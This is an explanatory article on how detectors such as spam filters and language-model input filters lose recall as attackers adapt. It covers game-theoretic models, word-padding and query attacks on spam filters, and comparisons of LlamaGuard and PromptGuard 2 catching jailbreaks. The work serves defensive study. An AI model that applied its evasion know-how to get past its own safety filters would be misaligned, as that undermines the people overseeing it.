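# How detectors lose accuracy when the people they catch adapt

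## What a detector's accuracy measures, and how an opponent changes it

A detector is a program that decides whether an input is malicious. Spam filters check emails, fraud models check card payments, antivirus programs check files, anti-cheat systems check how players behave in online games, and input filters check the prompts people type into a language model. Most modern detectors are classifiers, statistical models that learn from past examples with known answers. Developers test the model on other past examples, record how often it is right, and then release it.

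A classifier that sorts photographs of plants goes through the same steps, but plants do not change in response to it. People who send malicious inputs lose something each time a detector catches one, so they find out what gets through and send more of it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a mathematical game between spammers and defenders, and warned that a classifier's performance in such fields can degrade rapidly once it is in use. The accuracy measured before release then applies to inputs that people have stopped sending. The size of the loss, how soon it comes and how much of it defenders recover vary a good deal from field to field.

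### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each input a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for inputs that look more malicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it. The threshold splits all possible inputs into two regions, separated by a decision boundary. If a fraud model used only the size of a payment and the age of the account, each payment would be a point on a graph, and the boundary would be a line between the payments the model flags and those it lets through. Real models also have a boundary, but they use far too many measurements for anyone to draw it. To evade the detector, an attacker has to get an input across the boundary while keeping it fit for its purpose.

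A detector can err by letting a malicious input through (a false negative) or by flagging an innocent one (a false positive). Four measures are in common use, and Google, in its guide for machine-learning developers, defines them along these lines:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right.
- Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent inputs that the detector flags.
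- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious.

All four depend on the threshold. Raising it flags fewer innocent people but lets more attacks through. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared filters that screen prompts for language models and found that a detector from the company Deepset flagged 99.8% of the attacks but also 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

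Accuracy in the strict sense is a poor guide when malicious inputs are rare, and they usually are. If 1% of inputs are malicious, a model that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, as Google's guide points out. Rarity also drags down precision. Write *p* for the share of inputs that are malicious, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

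and when *p* is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *F* is tiny too. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the case of one malicious input for every hundred innocent ones. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate sounds excellent, and it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

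The classic version of this argument in security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day. Each break-in leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are malicious. If the detector catches every malicious record and raises one false alarm per 100,000 innocent ones, about two thirds of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson remarked that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

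### Recall depends on the mix of attacks

Precision therefore depends on how common attacks are. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the share of inputs that are malicious, but recall still varies with the kinds of malicious inputs the detector receives, because some are harder to detect than others.

The recall of LlamaGuard, Meta's input filter, depends on what people send it. In Fomin's comparison, it caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests. It caught 28.9% of jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role-play or some other framing to get past a model's safety training, and 15.2% of attempts to extract hidden information from the system. Its false positive rate was 3.0%.

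Let the attackers have several tactics, numbered by *k*. Write *r<sub>k</sub>* for the share of attacks with tactic *k* that the detector catches, and *w<sub>k</sub>(t)* for that tactic's share of all attacks at time *t*. The shares add up to 1. Recall at time *t* is then the weighted sum

$$R(t) = \sum_k w_k(t)\, r_k$$

The *r<sub>k</sub>* depend on the detector and its threshold, while the *w<sub>k</sub>* depend on the attackers. In a test before release, though, the *w<sub>k</sub>* depend on whoever put the test set together, and may have little to do with the detector or the attackers.

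The table shows how a hypothetical detector performs against three mixes of attacks. The detector catches tactic A 98% of the time and tactic B 20% of the time. The table also includes the other measures, which assume 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are malicious, and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of A / share of B | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 94.1% | 48.7% | 98.95% |
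| 50% / 50% | 59.0% | 37.3% | 98.60% |
| 20% / 80% | 35.6% | 26.4% | 98.37% |

The detector is the same in every row. Each percentage point of attacks that moves from A to B lowers recall by 0.78 points. Over the whole table, recall falls by more than half, while accuracy falls by only about 0.6 points. A model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than any of the three rows. The operator may not notice the problem, because the drop from about 193 alarms to about 135 looks like a month with fewer attacks.

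Arp and colleagues found a similar gap between the two measures in real data. They trained an Android malware detector called DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's official store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then trained it again with malicious apps from Google's store instead. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first setup, a web address belonging to Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the model had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Because they retrained the model each time, this result compares two detectors built the same way and is weaker evidence about a single detector left unchanged. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public input filters without retraining them and found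 them less accurate on newly written prompts than on prompts from published collections.

The mix of attacks can even change which of two detectors ranks higher. PromptGuard 2, another filter in Fomin's comparison, caught 36.7% of plain harmful requests and 48.5% of jailbreaks. If those were the only two kinds of attack, LlamaGuard would have higher recall when plain harmful requests made up more than about a quarter of the total. Below that share, PromptGuard 2 would have higher recall. PromptGuard 2 also flagged fewer innocent prompts, 0.4% against 3.0%, so the two filters were not equally strict. A buyer who relied on a test made up mostly of plain harmful requests could choose the worse filter for the traffic it later receives.

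The mix should move towards B even if no attacker understands the detector, because in the example 2 of every 100 attempts with tactic A get through, compared with 80 of every 100 with tactic B. Suppose attackers repeat whatever got through last time, in the same proportions. If they start with 95% A and 5% B, B's share of attacks rises to 68% after one round and recall drops to 45%. After a second round, recall falls to 21%.

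Real attackers are slower, and using B may have drawbacks for them. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary leaves an input unchanged when disguising it would lose more than getting it through would gain. A spammer will not rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. A tactic that evades the detector but earns little can stay rare for a long time.

As long as attackers use only tactics A and B, recall cannot fall below 20%, the lower of the two catch rates. But someone may invent a tactic C. None of the attacks in the test used C, so the detector's catch rate for it had no effect on the published figure.

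### Ordinary drift and adversarial drift

Machine-learning researchers have an older and broader term for such changes, concept drift, which covers any change over time in the inputs, or in how the inputs relate to the right label, whatever the cause. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on spotting drift in security data, writes the two parts as *P<sub>t</sub>(X)*, the distribution of inputs at time *t*, and *P<sub>t</sub>(y|X)*, the probability of each label given the input. An increase in shoppers' spending in December changes *P<sub>t</sub>(X)*. If criminals take over a harmless website, *P<sub>t</sub>(y|X)* changes, because an email with the same link now deserves a different label.

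Adversarial drift is the part of concept drift that is a response to the detector itself. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks by which it differs from the ordinary kind: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and its purpose is to defeat that classifier. The second mark matters most. Two defenders could start from the same data, draw the boundary in different places, and afterwards face different attacks, because their attackers would be getting around different lines. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that the designer has some control over the drift that will follow. (Usage is not uniform. *Learn to Adapt* applies the same term to inputs that an adversary injects in order to fool the monitor that watches for drift.)

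Dalvi and colleagues had pointed out in 2004 that existing learning methods for concept drift let the source of the data change over time, but did not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". In the weighted sum, ordinary drift changes the shares *w<sub>k</sub>* for reasons unconnected with the catch rates *r<sub>k</sub>*. Under adversarial drift, later shares depend on current catch rates, and the shares grow where the catch rates are lowest.

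The usual response to ordinary drift is to retrain on recent data, assuming that next month will look like last month. When there is an opponent, the new model itself changes next month's attacks. If the defender raises the catch rate on tactic B from 20% to 95%, B usually fails, and the attackers who had moved to it have a reason to look for another tactic. Retraining still helps, often a lot, but recall measured on last month's attacks will tend to overstate recall on next month's.

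The two kinds of drift are harder to tell apart in practice than to define, because the distinction depends on whether attackers would have changed in the same way if the defender had run a different detector. A kind of spam may vanish because the filter caught it or because the product stopped selling, and the operator's logs would show a decline in either case. Most real declines probably involve both kinds of drift, and a drop in recall alone does not prove that anyone adapted.

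### How attackers learn where the boundary is

The easiest way for an attacker to learn what a detector accepts is to submit inputs and see how it responds. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this query access. The attacker may receive only the model's label, but a score is more useful because it shows whether a change helped even when the input was still blocked. A spammer can open an account with the mail provider and send messages to it. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a systematic version, in which the attacker starts from one sample, tries increasingly different variations, keeps those that the detector accepts as legitimate, and then combines them into a large and varied batch of attacks.

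An attacker may also study a copy of the detector. Anyone can buy an antivirus program, and the source code of some detectors, such as the spam filter SpamBayes, is public. An attacker without a copy can sometimes reconstruct one from enough of the detector's answers, which NIST lists as model extraction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) advises designers to assume that the opponent knows the learning algorithm, as cryptographers assume that the opponent knows the cipher.

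Most attackers probably do neither, and instead buy or borrow what has worked for someone else. There is an organised market for such tools. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, announced the seizure of four web domains and a server behind a "crypting" business, which altered malicious software so that antivirus programs would have trouble recognising it. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, described a related testing service. Criminals disguised their software, tested it against antivirus products on AVCheck or a similar site, and released it only once it went undetected. The versions that failed did not reach victims' machines, so a defender who collected samples from those machines saw only the versions that had passed.

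### The order of moves

The two sides take turns. The defender releases a detector, and attackers observe it by any of the routes above and adapt. The defender notices and releases an update, and the attackers adapt again. Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering this way. They start with a classifier that assumes no one has tampered with the data, work out the adversary's best reply to it, and then fit a new classifier to that reply. Huang and colleagues use the same order in their game, where the defender commits to a learning method and the attacker then chooses an attack, possibly with full knowledge of that method.

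Attackers have an advantage because they can respond to a detector after it is built. Accuracy figures often come out high because developers usually measure accuracy before attackers respond, using a static test, which is a fixed set of inputs gathered without regard to the detector. In an adaptive test, testers try to anticipate the attackers' response by studying the detector and revising their attacks before anyone records its accuracy. This takes more work, and the result depends on how good the testers are and how long they have.

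The defender cannot start retraining until someone discovers that the detector has been missing attacks, and this label delay can be long. The new training data will also include inputs that attackers wrote, some perhaps to mislead the next model. Huang and colleagues call these causative attacks, as opposed to exploratory attacks, which only probe the detector. Sometimes retraining cannot help. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss attackers who learn enough about legitimate inputs to imitate them perfectly in everything the detector measures. No boundary then separates the two classes, and the defender has to find something new to measure.

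When the update works, the people the detector catches adapt again, and the cycle repeats. It stops if the two sides reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither gains by changing alone. Recall then stays constant, though it may be well below its level at release.

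## Spam filters: the first model of the game, with its numbers

In 2004 the standard way to filter spam was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. Spammers had already learned to fool it by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. When filters adapted to those tricks, spammers found others. Dalvi and colleagues modeled this contest as a game between spammer and filter, and tested the model on real email. They knew of no earlier systematic treatment of such contests.

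### How naive Bayes scores a message

A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and turns the two counts into a score:

$$s(w) = \ln\frac{P(w \mid \text{spam})}{P(w \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

A word found in 6% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail scores ln 6, or about 1.8. A word found in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail scores about −1.6. To score a message, the filter adds up the scores of its words, plus a constant that reflects how common spam is overall. The method is "naive" because simple addition is correct only if words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail, and they don't. (In some versions the absence of a word also has a score, which changes the arithmetic a little.)

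The threshold for the total score depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the filter gains 1 point for every correct decision and loses 1 for every spam message it misses and 10 for every legitimate message it blocks. With these values, flagging a message is worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam are better than 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. They also tried penalties of 100 and 1,000 for blocking legitimate mail. At 1,000, the probability has to reach 99.8%.

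The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that the filter blocks. The spammer loses 1 for each word they add or replace.

### The cheapest disguise

Suppose a message scores 2.4 above the threshold. The spammer knows four innocent words that would lower the score by 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and each costs 1 to add. The three strongest lower it by only 2.2, so the spammer needs all four, which lower it by 2.6 and get the message through. Adding them costs 4 and getting through earns 20, for a net gain of 16. If the only available words lowered the score by 0.1 each, the spammer would need 24 of them, which would cost more than the message earned. The spammer would then send the message unchanged, and the filter would catch it.

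Dalvi and colleagues call the result of the cheapest successful changes the minimum cost camouflage of a message. If change *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>* and lowers the score by *d<sub>i</sub>*, and the message stands *g* above the threshold, the spammer looks for the set of changes *S* that solves

$$\min_S \sum_{i \in S} c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} d_i \ge g$$

When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer does best by adding the strongest words first and stopping as soon as the message passes. When penalties differ, two weaker words may get the message through at a lower total penalty than one strong word. Choosing the words is then a form of the knapsack problem, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rounding the scores, which gave a near-exact answer in about half a second per email.

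### What the disguise did to the filter

Dalvi and colleagues ran their main test on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. In one condition the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and in another could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a dictionary database. The table gives the results for a false-positive penalty of 10, with recall and accuracy calculated from the published counts. The "adversary-aware" filter is one they designed to account for the spammer's changes.

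| Filter | Spam | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original | 94 | 2 | 80.5% | 96.7% |
| Plain | Words added | 481 | 2 | 0% | 83.3% |
| Adversary-aware | Words added | 93 | 0 | 80.7% | 96.8% |
| Plain | Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 15.2% | 85.8% |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 | 65.9% | 94.3% |

Once the spammer added words, the plain filter caught no spam, but its accuracy was 83.3%. Accuracy would have been slightly higher with no filter, at 83.4%, because the plain filter still blocked two legitimate messages. Synonyms did less damage, probably because most words have only a few and the spammer could not always find a useful one.

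Dalvi and colleagues also tested the filter on mail that differed for reasons unrelated to the filter. They trained it on Ling-Spam and tested it on a second collection, where the legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. The results were only marginally worse than after training on the second collection itself. The change of subject matter therefore did far less damage than 20 well-chosen words, which were enough to defeat the filter completely.

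### A filter that allows for the disguise

The adversary-aware filter differs from the plain one only in how it calculates the probability that a spammer would send a given message. It finds all the spam messages whose easiest disguise would be the message that arrived, and adds up their probabilities.

Minimal disguises are recognisable because the spammer adds no more words than necessary. In the example above, the disguised message is 0.2 below the threshold, and removing even the weakest of the four added words would put it 0.2 above. A message is therefore suspicious if removing any one of its innocent words would get it caught. Checking for this restored recall almost exactly to the plain filter's level on undisguised spam when the spammer added words, but only partly when the spammer used synonyms.

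The adversary-aware filter also blocked no legitimate mail in the word-adding test, because it was designed on the assumption that a spammer who can disguise a message always will. It therefore treats a message that looks like blatant, undisguised spam as legitimate. If a spammer sent the original messages without any disguise, this filter would let through the ones that the plain filter used to catch. Its 93 misses were measured only against a spammer who always uses the disguise the filter was built for.

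### The repeated game

After the filter's reply it is the spammer's turn again. Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game on Ling-Spam for a series of rounds. In each round the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the decisions of the filter then in use, found the cheapest disguises against that model and sent the disguised spam. The filter then adapted to the new disguises. The adversary-aware filter did better than a plain one in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values. (They proved that a simplified game, in which a change either costs one unit or is impossible, always has an equilibrium.)

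This happened because the value of the good words kept changing. For example, the word "syntax" might appear in 20% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam, which gives it a score of −3.0. Spammers start adding it, until it appears in 60% of spam. The next model, trained on that mail, gives it a score of +1.1, so "syntax" now makes a message look more like spam. Spammers drop it and use other words. In the next round it appears almost only in legitimate mail, its score returns to −3.0, and spammers start using it again.

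Part of this swing comes from the experiment's setup, in which each new model learned only from the latest round. A filter trained on several rounds together would probably swing less, though Dalvi and colleagues did not test one.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The model assumes that both players have full information. The spammer knows the score of every word and the filter's payoffs, and the filter is designed with knowledge of how much each disguise reduces the spammer's payoff. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this is unlikely in practice, but thought that each side could make a rough guess. The assumption makes the spammer stronger than most real ones, so the loss of all 481 messages is best read as the damage an expert could do with 20 words. Ling-Spam may also have made the attack easier, because its legitimate mail is all about linguistics, and a few technical terms probably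 mark a message as legitimate more strongly than any word would in ordinary mail.

Other assumptions favour the filter. In the single-round test, the spammer believes that the filter is still plain naive Bayes. In the repeated game, the spammer responds to the new filter, but always by approximating it with naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues defended this by showing that the approximation performed about as well as the real filter. But two filters can make similar numbers of mistakes and still have different weak spots, so a spammer who knew how the real filter worked might have found easier ways past it.

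### Learning the boundary by asking

A year later, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer fully knows the filter. The spammer now has only one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and the ability to send test messages and see whether they pass. The goal is to find one message that passes and is nearly as good an advertisement as the best one that could pass, which doesn't require mapping the whole decision boundary.

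Their proofs cover linear classifiers, which score an input by adding up weighted measurements. Naive Bayes is one of these. When the measurements can take any value, the search goes as follows:

1. Start from the blocked message and change one measurement at a time to match the accepted message, until the filter's answer flips. The last two versions lie on opposite sides of the boundary and differ in only one measurement.
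2. Narrow the gap between them by repeated halving, which gives a message almost exactly on the boundary.
3. From there, change each of the other measurements in turn and see how far it has to move before the answer flips. A measurement that has to move only a little has a large weight.
4. Go back to the ideal spam message and change only the measurement with the most weight for its cost.

Lowd and Meek proved that this method comes within any chosen margin of the lowest possible cost, and that the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Trying every combination would take exponentially many queries.

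Spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, so there is no numerical value to halve. Finding out whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision can be extremely hard (the problem is NP-complete), but the spammer doesn't need to know. The spammer starts with the accepted message and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal spam, then undoes any difference the message can pass without, and looks for two differences that a single new one could replace. When neither step works any more, the remaining disguise has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that every change counts equally. This is because a disguise less than half as long would have to contain at least one change that helps the message pass more than the two weakest changes in the current disguise combined, and the search would have found that swap.

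Lowd and Meek tested the second method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the median attack took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words against naive Bayes, and took 119,000 queries and changed 10 words against maximum entropy. Limiting the spammer to 1,000 words cut the median to between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, and in most cases the disguise changed only a few more words. More than half of all disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of word changes, and the worst made 50% more changes than necessary.

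These figures exclude the attacks that failed at the first step, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. The filters also blocked 10% of legitimate mail, more than most people would accept, although part of that came from mistakes in the recipients' labels.

Sending hundreds of thousands of test messages to disguise one email is a lot of effort, but it is easier to justify if the spammer can reuse what the queries reveal. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of innocent words that could disguise many messages. The table shows how many words it took to get half of the currently blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

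| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Took the first words that worked | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searched for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The spammer in the first row sent no test messages and picked words that were common in news articles or old internet discussions but rare in an archive of spam. Whether test messages are worthwhile depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter protecting 1,000 accounts.

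The attack also reversed the ranking of the two filters. On ordinary test mail, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, partly because it gave some words very large weights. Those words were also the most useful to a spammer. Under the strongest attack, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam than before and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They took 5,000 newer messages, disguised the spam among them and added them to the original training data with extra weight. Both filters then caught about as much disguised spam as they had caught undisguised spam before the attack. They also still caught undisguised spam, because the old messages remained in the training data. But the test spam was disguised with the same word lists as the retraining spam, so the test didn't measure how well the retrained filters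 would catch spam that used a new list. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

They considered having the filter give some wrong answers at random to confuse the spammer, but thought this would achieve little. The spammer could send each test message several times and go by the most common result, and the added errors would make the filter less accurate.

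### What real spammers did

Spammers did adapt. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported on an MIT talk by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile. He described disguises he had seen in real messages, from spellings like "V1agra" to tricks with an email's formatting code. The Hotmail data also show evidence of the cycle. When Lowd and Meek added random dictionary words to spam, the naive Bayes filter rated the messages as more like spam, because so many spammers had already padded their messages this way that a random word had become a mild sign of spam.

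Most spammers seem to have adapted slowly, though. A developer of SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, wrote on jmason.ie (2005) about one rule that looked for a structural feature of spam. The rule stayed about equally effective during the four months when it was in the project's code but not yet in a release. After the release its hit rate fell a little, but in May 2005, about eight months later, it still matched a good share of spam. The developer suspected that many spammers used pirated copies of bulk-mailing software and could not get updates. SpamAssassin combines many rules, so spammers had little to gain by evading this one alone. Even so, their response was much slower than that of the spammer in the game, who finds the best disguise in every round.

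Retraining on padded spam can itself cause errors. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed experiments on this and pointed to one in which the affected filter became too likely to classify messages as spam, and so blocked more legitimate mail, even though the padding did not get the spam delivered.

### Gmail in 2025 and 2026

Google has advertised nearly the same figure for Gmail for more than ten years. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) based the figure in its title on the fact that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam. Recall, the share of spam that the filter catches, also depends on how much of the incoming mail is spam. An inbox with 0.1% spam means that the filter catches about 99.9% of spam if half of all incoming mail is spam, but about 99.1% if only a tenth is.

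Google has since stated the figure as a share of spam stopped. In *Our fight against fraud*, Courington (2026) wrote that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. The figure has stayed steady for a long time while spammers kept changing their methods, which is evidence that a well-funded defender can keep up. However, Google is the only source for the figure, and Courington gives no false positive rate.

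Some changes would also be too small to show in the 99.9% figure. If 15 billion blocked messages are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million a day get through. Google blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day (Ramírez, 2026, *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*), which is under 1% of everything it blocks. If all 15 million missed messages were phishing, Gmail would be catching only about 87% of phishing, and the overall figure would still be 99.9%. The true rate is probably much higher, and Google may mean that 99.9% holds for each kind of threat separately. But a combined figure made up mostly of ordinary spam is a poor measure of how well Gmail catches the rarer and more harmful messages.

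Google's other announcements suggest that its filters still had room to improve. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credited a new language model with blocking 20% more spam. A filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam could not block 20% more of the same mail, so the two numbers must come from different counts. Wen also reported that users had complained of 35% fewer scams than in the same weeks of the previous year, and that the model reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Faster review shortens the label delay, so a new disguise stops working sooner. Wen still expected a second wave later in the season, as attackers adjusted.

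Newer disguises rely less on wording. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes fake renewal notices inside calendar invitations and phishing pages hidden in documents on trusted cloud services. Filters that judge a link by its website's reputation will let those pages through. Kaspersky, a security company, saw similar methods in 2025, when spam made up 45% of the world's email by its count. SunStar's *Kaspersky reports 15% growth in malicious email attacks in 2025* describes attackers putting links into QR codes and sending spam through OpenAI's system for inviting colleagues, so that it came from a genuine OpenAI address. A calendar scheme from the late 2010s also came back. Its return resembles the way good words regained their value in the repeated game, though Kaspersky did not establish why the scheme came back.

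Writing new versions of a message has also become easier. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group that, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), had used Google's own AI model to help write its spam. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, this lowers the cost of each change, so spammers have reason to disguise messages that previously weren't worth the effort.

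More wanted mail may be missing the inbox, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Alaa's *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* reports that the share of senders' mail reaching the Gmail inbox fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. The data come from Validity, a company that sells email tools to marketers. Gmail may have become stricter, or senders may have been sending more unwanted mail.

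At least one failure that year had a technical cause unrelated to spammers. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at high rates for nearly five hours. Google (2026) traced the problem to a temporary fault in one component, which set off enough automatic retries to overload the checking system. Gmail put a warning on the messages it had not scanned, and engineers fixed the problem by adding capacity and limiting retries.

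## Later models: when the game settles and when it does not

Dalvi and colleagues did not find a point at which their repeated game between spammer and filter settles. Later researchers worked out when such a game settles and how well the detector works once it has. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton argued in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* that it can settle because each side's moves also have drawbacks for that side. A spammer who disguises a message more heavily gets fewer replies, and a defender who makes the filter stricter blocks more legitimate mail. Eventually, each side would lose more than it gained from another change.

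They simulated this with innocent and malicious inputs, each described by six measurements. A malicious input that got through earned the attacker 1, minus a penalty that grew with the size of the disguise. The table shows the attacker's average gain per malicious input.

| Cost of a false alarm, relative to a missed attack | No disguise | Free disguise | Penalty rate 0.2 | Penalty rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
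| Equal | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Twice as high | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| Ten times as high | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

Disguise helped the attacker greatly when it carried no penalty. With even the smaller penalty, the best disguise Kantarcioglu and colleagues found was barely better than none, so the attacker had little reason to use it. (Their search was approximate and may have missed better disguises.) But the defender can still do badly in a settled game. In the bottom row, 61% of undisguised attacks get through because the defender is so afraid of false alarms. Kantarcioglu and colleagues therefore advised defenders to choose measurements by how well the detector would do at equilibrium. This favours things attackers find hard to change, such as a message's source network address, over its wording.

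### Who moves first

In that model the attacker moves first, and the defender then fits a classifier to the disguise. The same three researchers also used this order in later work. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) objected to it in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, because if attackers reveal their future inputs in advance, the defender has only an ordinary learning problem to solve.

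Kantarcioglu and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer kept this form but had the defender commit first. In simultaneous play, each side instead chooses without seeing the other's choice, and an equilibrium is called a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a defender can run either check A, which catches only tactic A, or check B, which catches only tactic B, but not both. If both sides choose in secret, the attacker has to guess. If the defender commits to check A and the attacker finds out, the attacker uses tactic B every time and recall is zero.

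A shipped detector fits the Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first, because the developer fixes the model at release and attackers can then probe it. Brückner and Scheffer pointed out that the Nash strategy is safe for the defender only if the attacker also plays it, the game has only one equilibrium, and the attacker knows nothing about the model beforehand. The last condition fails here because attackers can learn about the model by probing it.

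There is also a case for simultaneous play. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, called it pessimistic to assume a fully informed attacker, since email providers and card companies do not publish full details of their security. They also noted that a defender who can retrain on every new attack in effect plays the simultaneous game repeatedly. Most real detectors probably fall between the two games, and closer to the defender-first game the longer they go without an update.

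Whether the simultaneous game settles also depends on penalties. Brückner and colleagues proved that it has exactly one equilibrium if the defender's penalty for extreme weights, multiplied by the attacker's penalty for large changes, is large enough. On real email, their calculations reached the same equilibrium from different starting points even when this product was up to four times smaller than the proof requires. With much weaker penalties, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

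Brückner and Scheffer design their Stackelberg filter to account for the spammer's reply. The filter scores a message by adding up weighted measurements, and the spammer's penalty for altering a message grows with the square of the change. The spammer's best disguise therefore changes each measurement in proportion to its weight. In one version of the model, the defender does best by leaving a wider margin on the spam side of the boundary than on the legitimate side, so that disguised spam still falls on the spam side.

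They trained several filters on 400 messages at a time from the oldest part of each of four email collections and tested them on later messages. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Compared with a filter built for simultaneous play, it did significantly better in 16 and significantly worse in 14. Allowing for an opponent clearly helped, but the order of moves made little difference. On a collection that covered only a few months, most filters did about equally well. The spammers had written these messages to get past other filters, so the test measured how well the filters coped with changing spam, not how spammers would have responded to these filters.

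### Moving the threshold in advance

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a Stackelberg game that gives the simplest picture of how a detector can plan for attackers' replies. Suppose a detector flags inputs that score 60 or more, which would be the right threshold if nobody adapted. An attacker loses 1 unit of payoff for each point it lowers its score and gains 10 units if it gets through. Attackers who score from 60 to just under 70 lower their scores to just below 60 and get through. Attackers who score 70 or more would lose at least as much as they gained, so they keep their scores and the detector catches them.

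The defender can allow for this by setting the threshold at 50. An attacker who starts at 60 now has to drop more than 10 points, which isn't worth it. The detector again catches everyone the old threshold was meant to catch, but it also flags innocent people who score from 50 to just under 60. In general, if getting through is worth *v* and each point costs *c*, the threshold has to fall by *v*/*c*. If the cost per point halves, attackers will drop up to 20 points, so the threshold must fall to 40. If 1% of innocent people score at least 60, 3% at least 50 and 8% at least 40, lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 raises the false positive rate from 1% to 8%, although the attackers' original inputs have not changed.

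Hardt and colleagues mostly considered situations in which everyone adapts. If a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, any parent can buy more books. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the pass mark rises from 50 to 52 and accuracy stays perfect, because people who deserve to pass also raise their scores. Innocent people rarely adapt to a detector. Brückner and Scheffer remarked that few legitimate senders change how they write to get past spam filters, except perhaps senders of newsletters. So a stricter threshold gives a detector more false positives.

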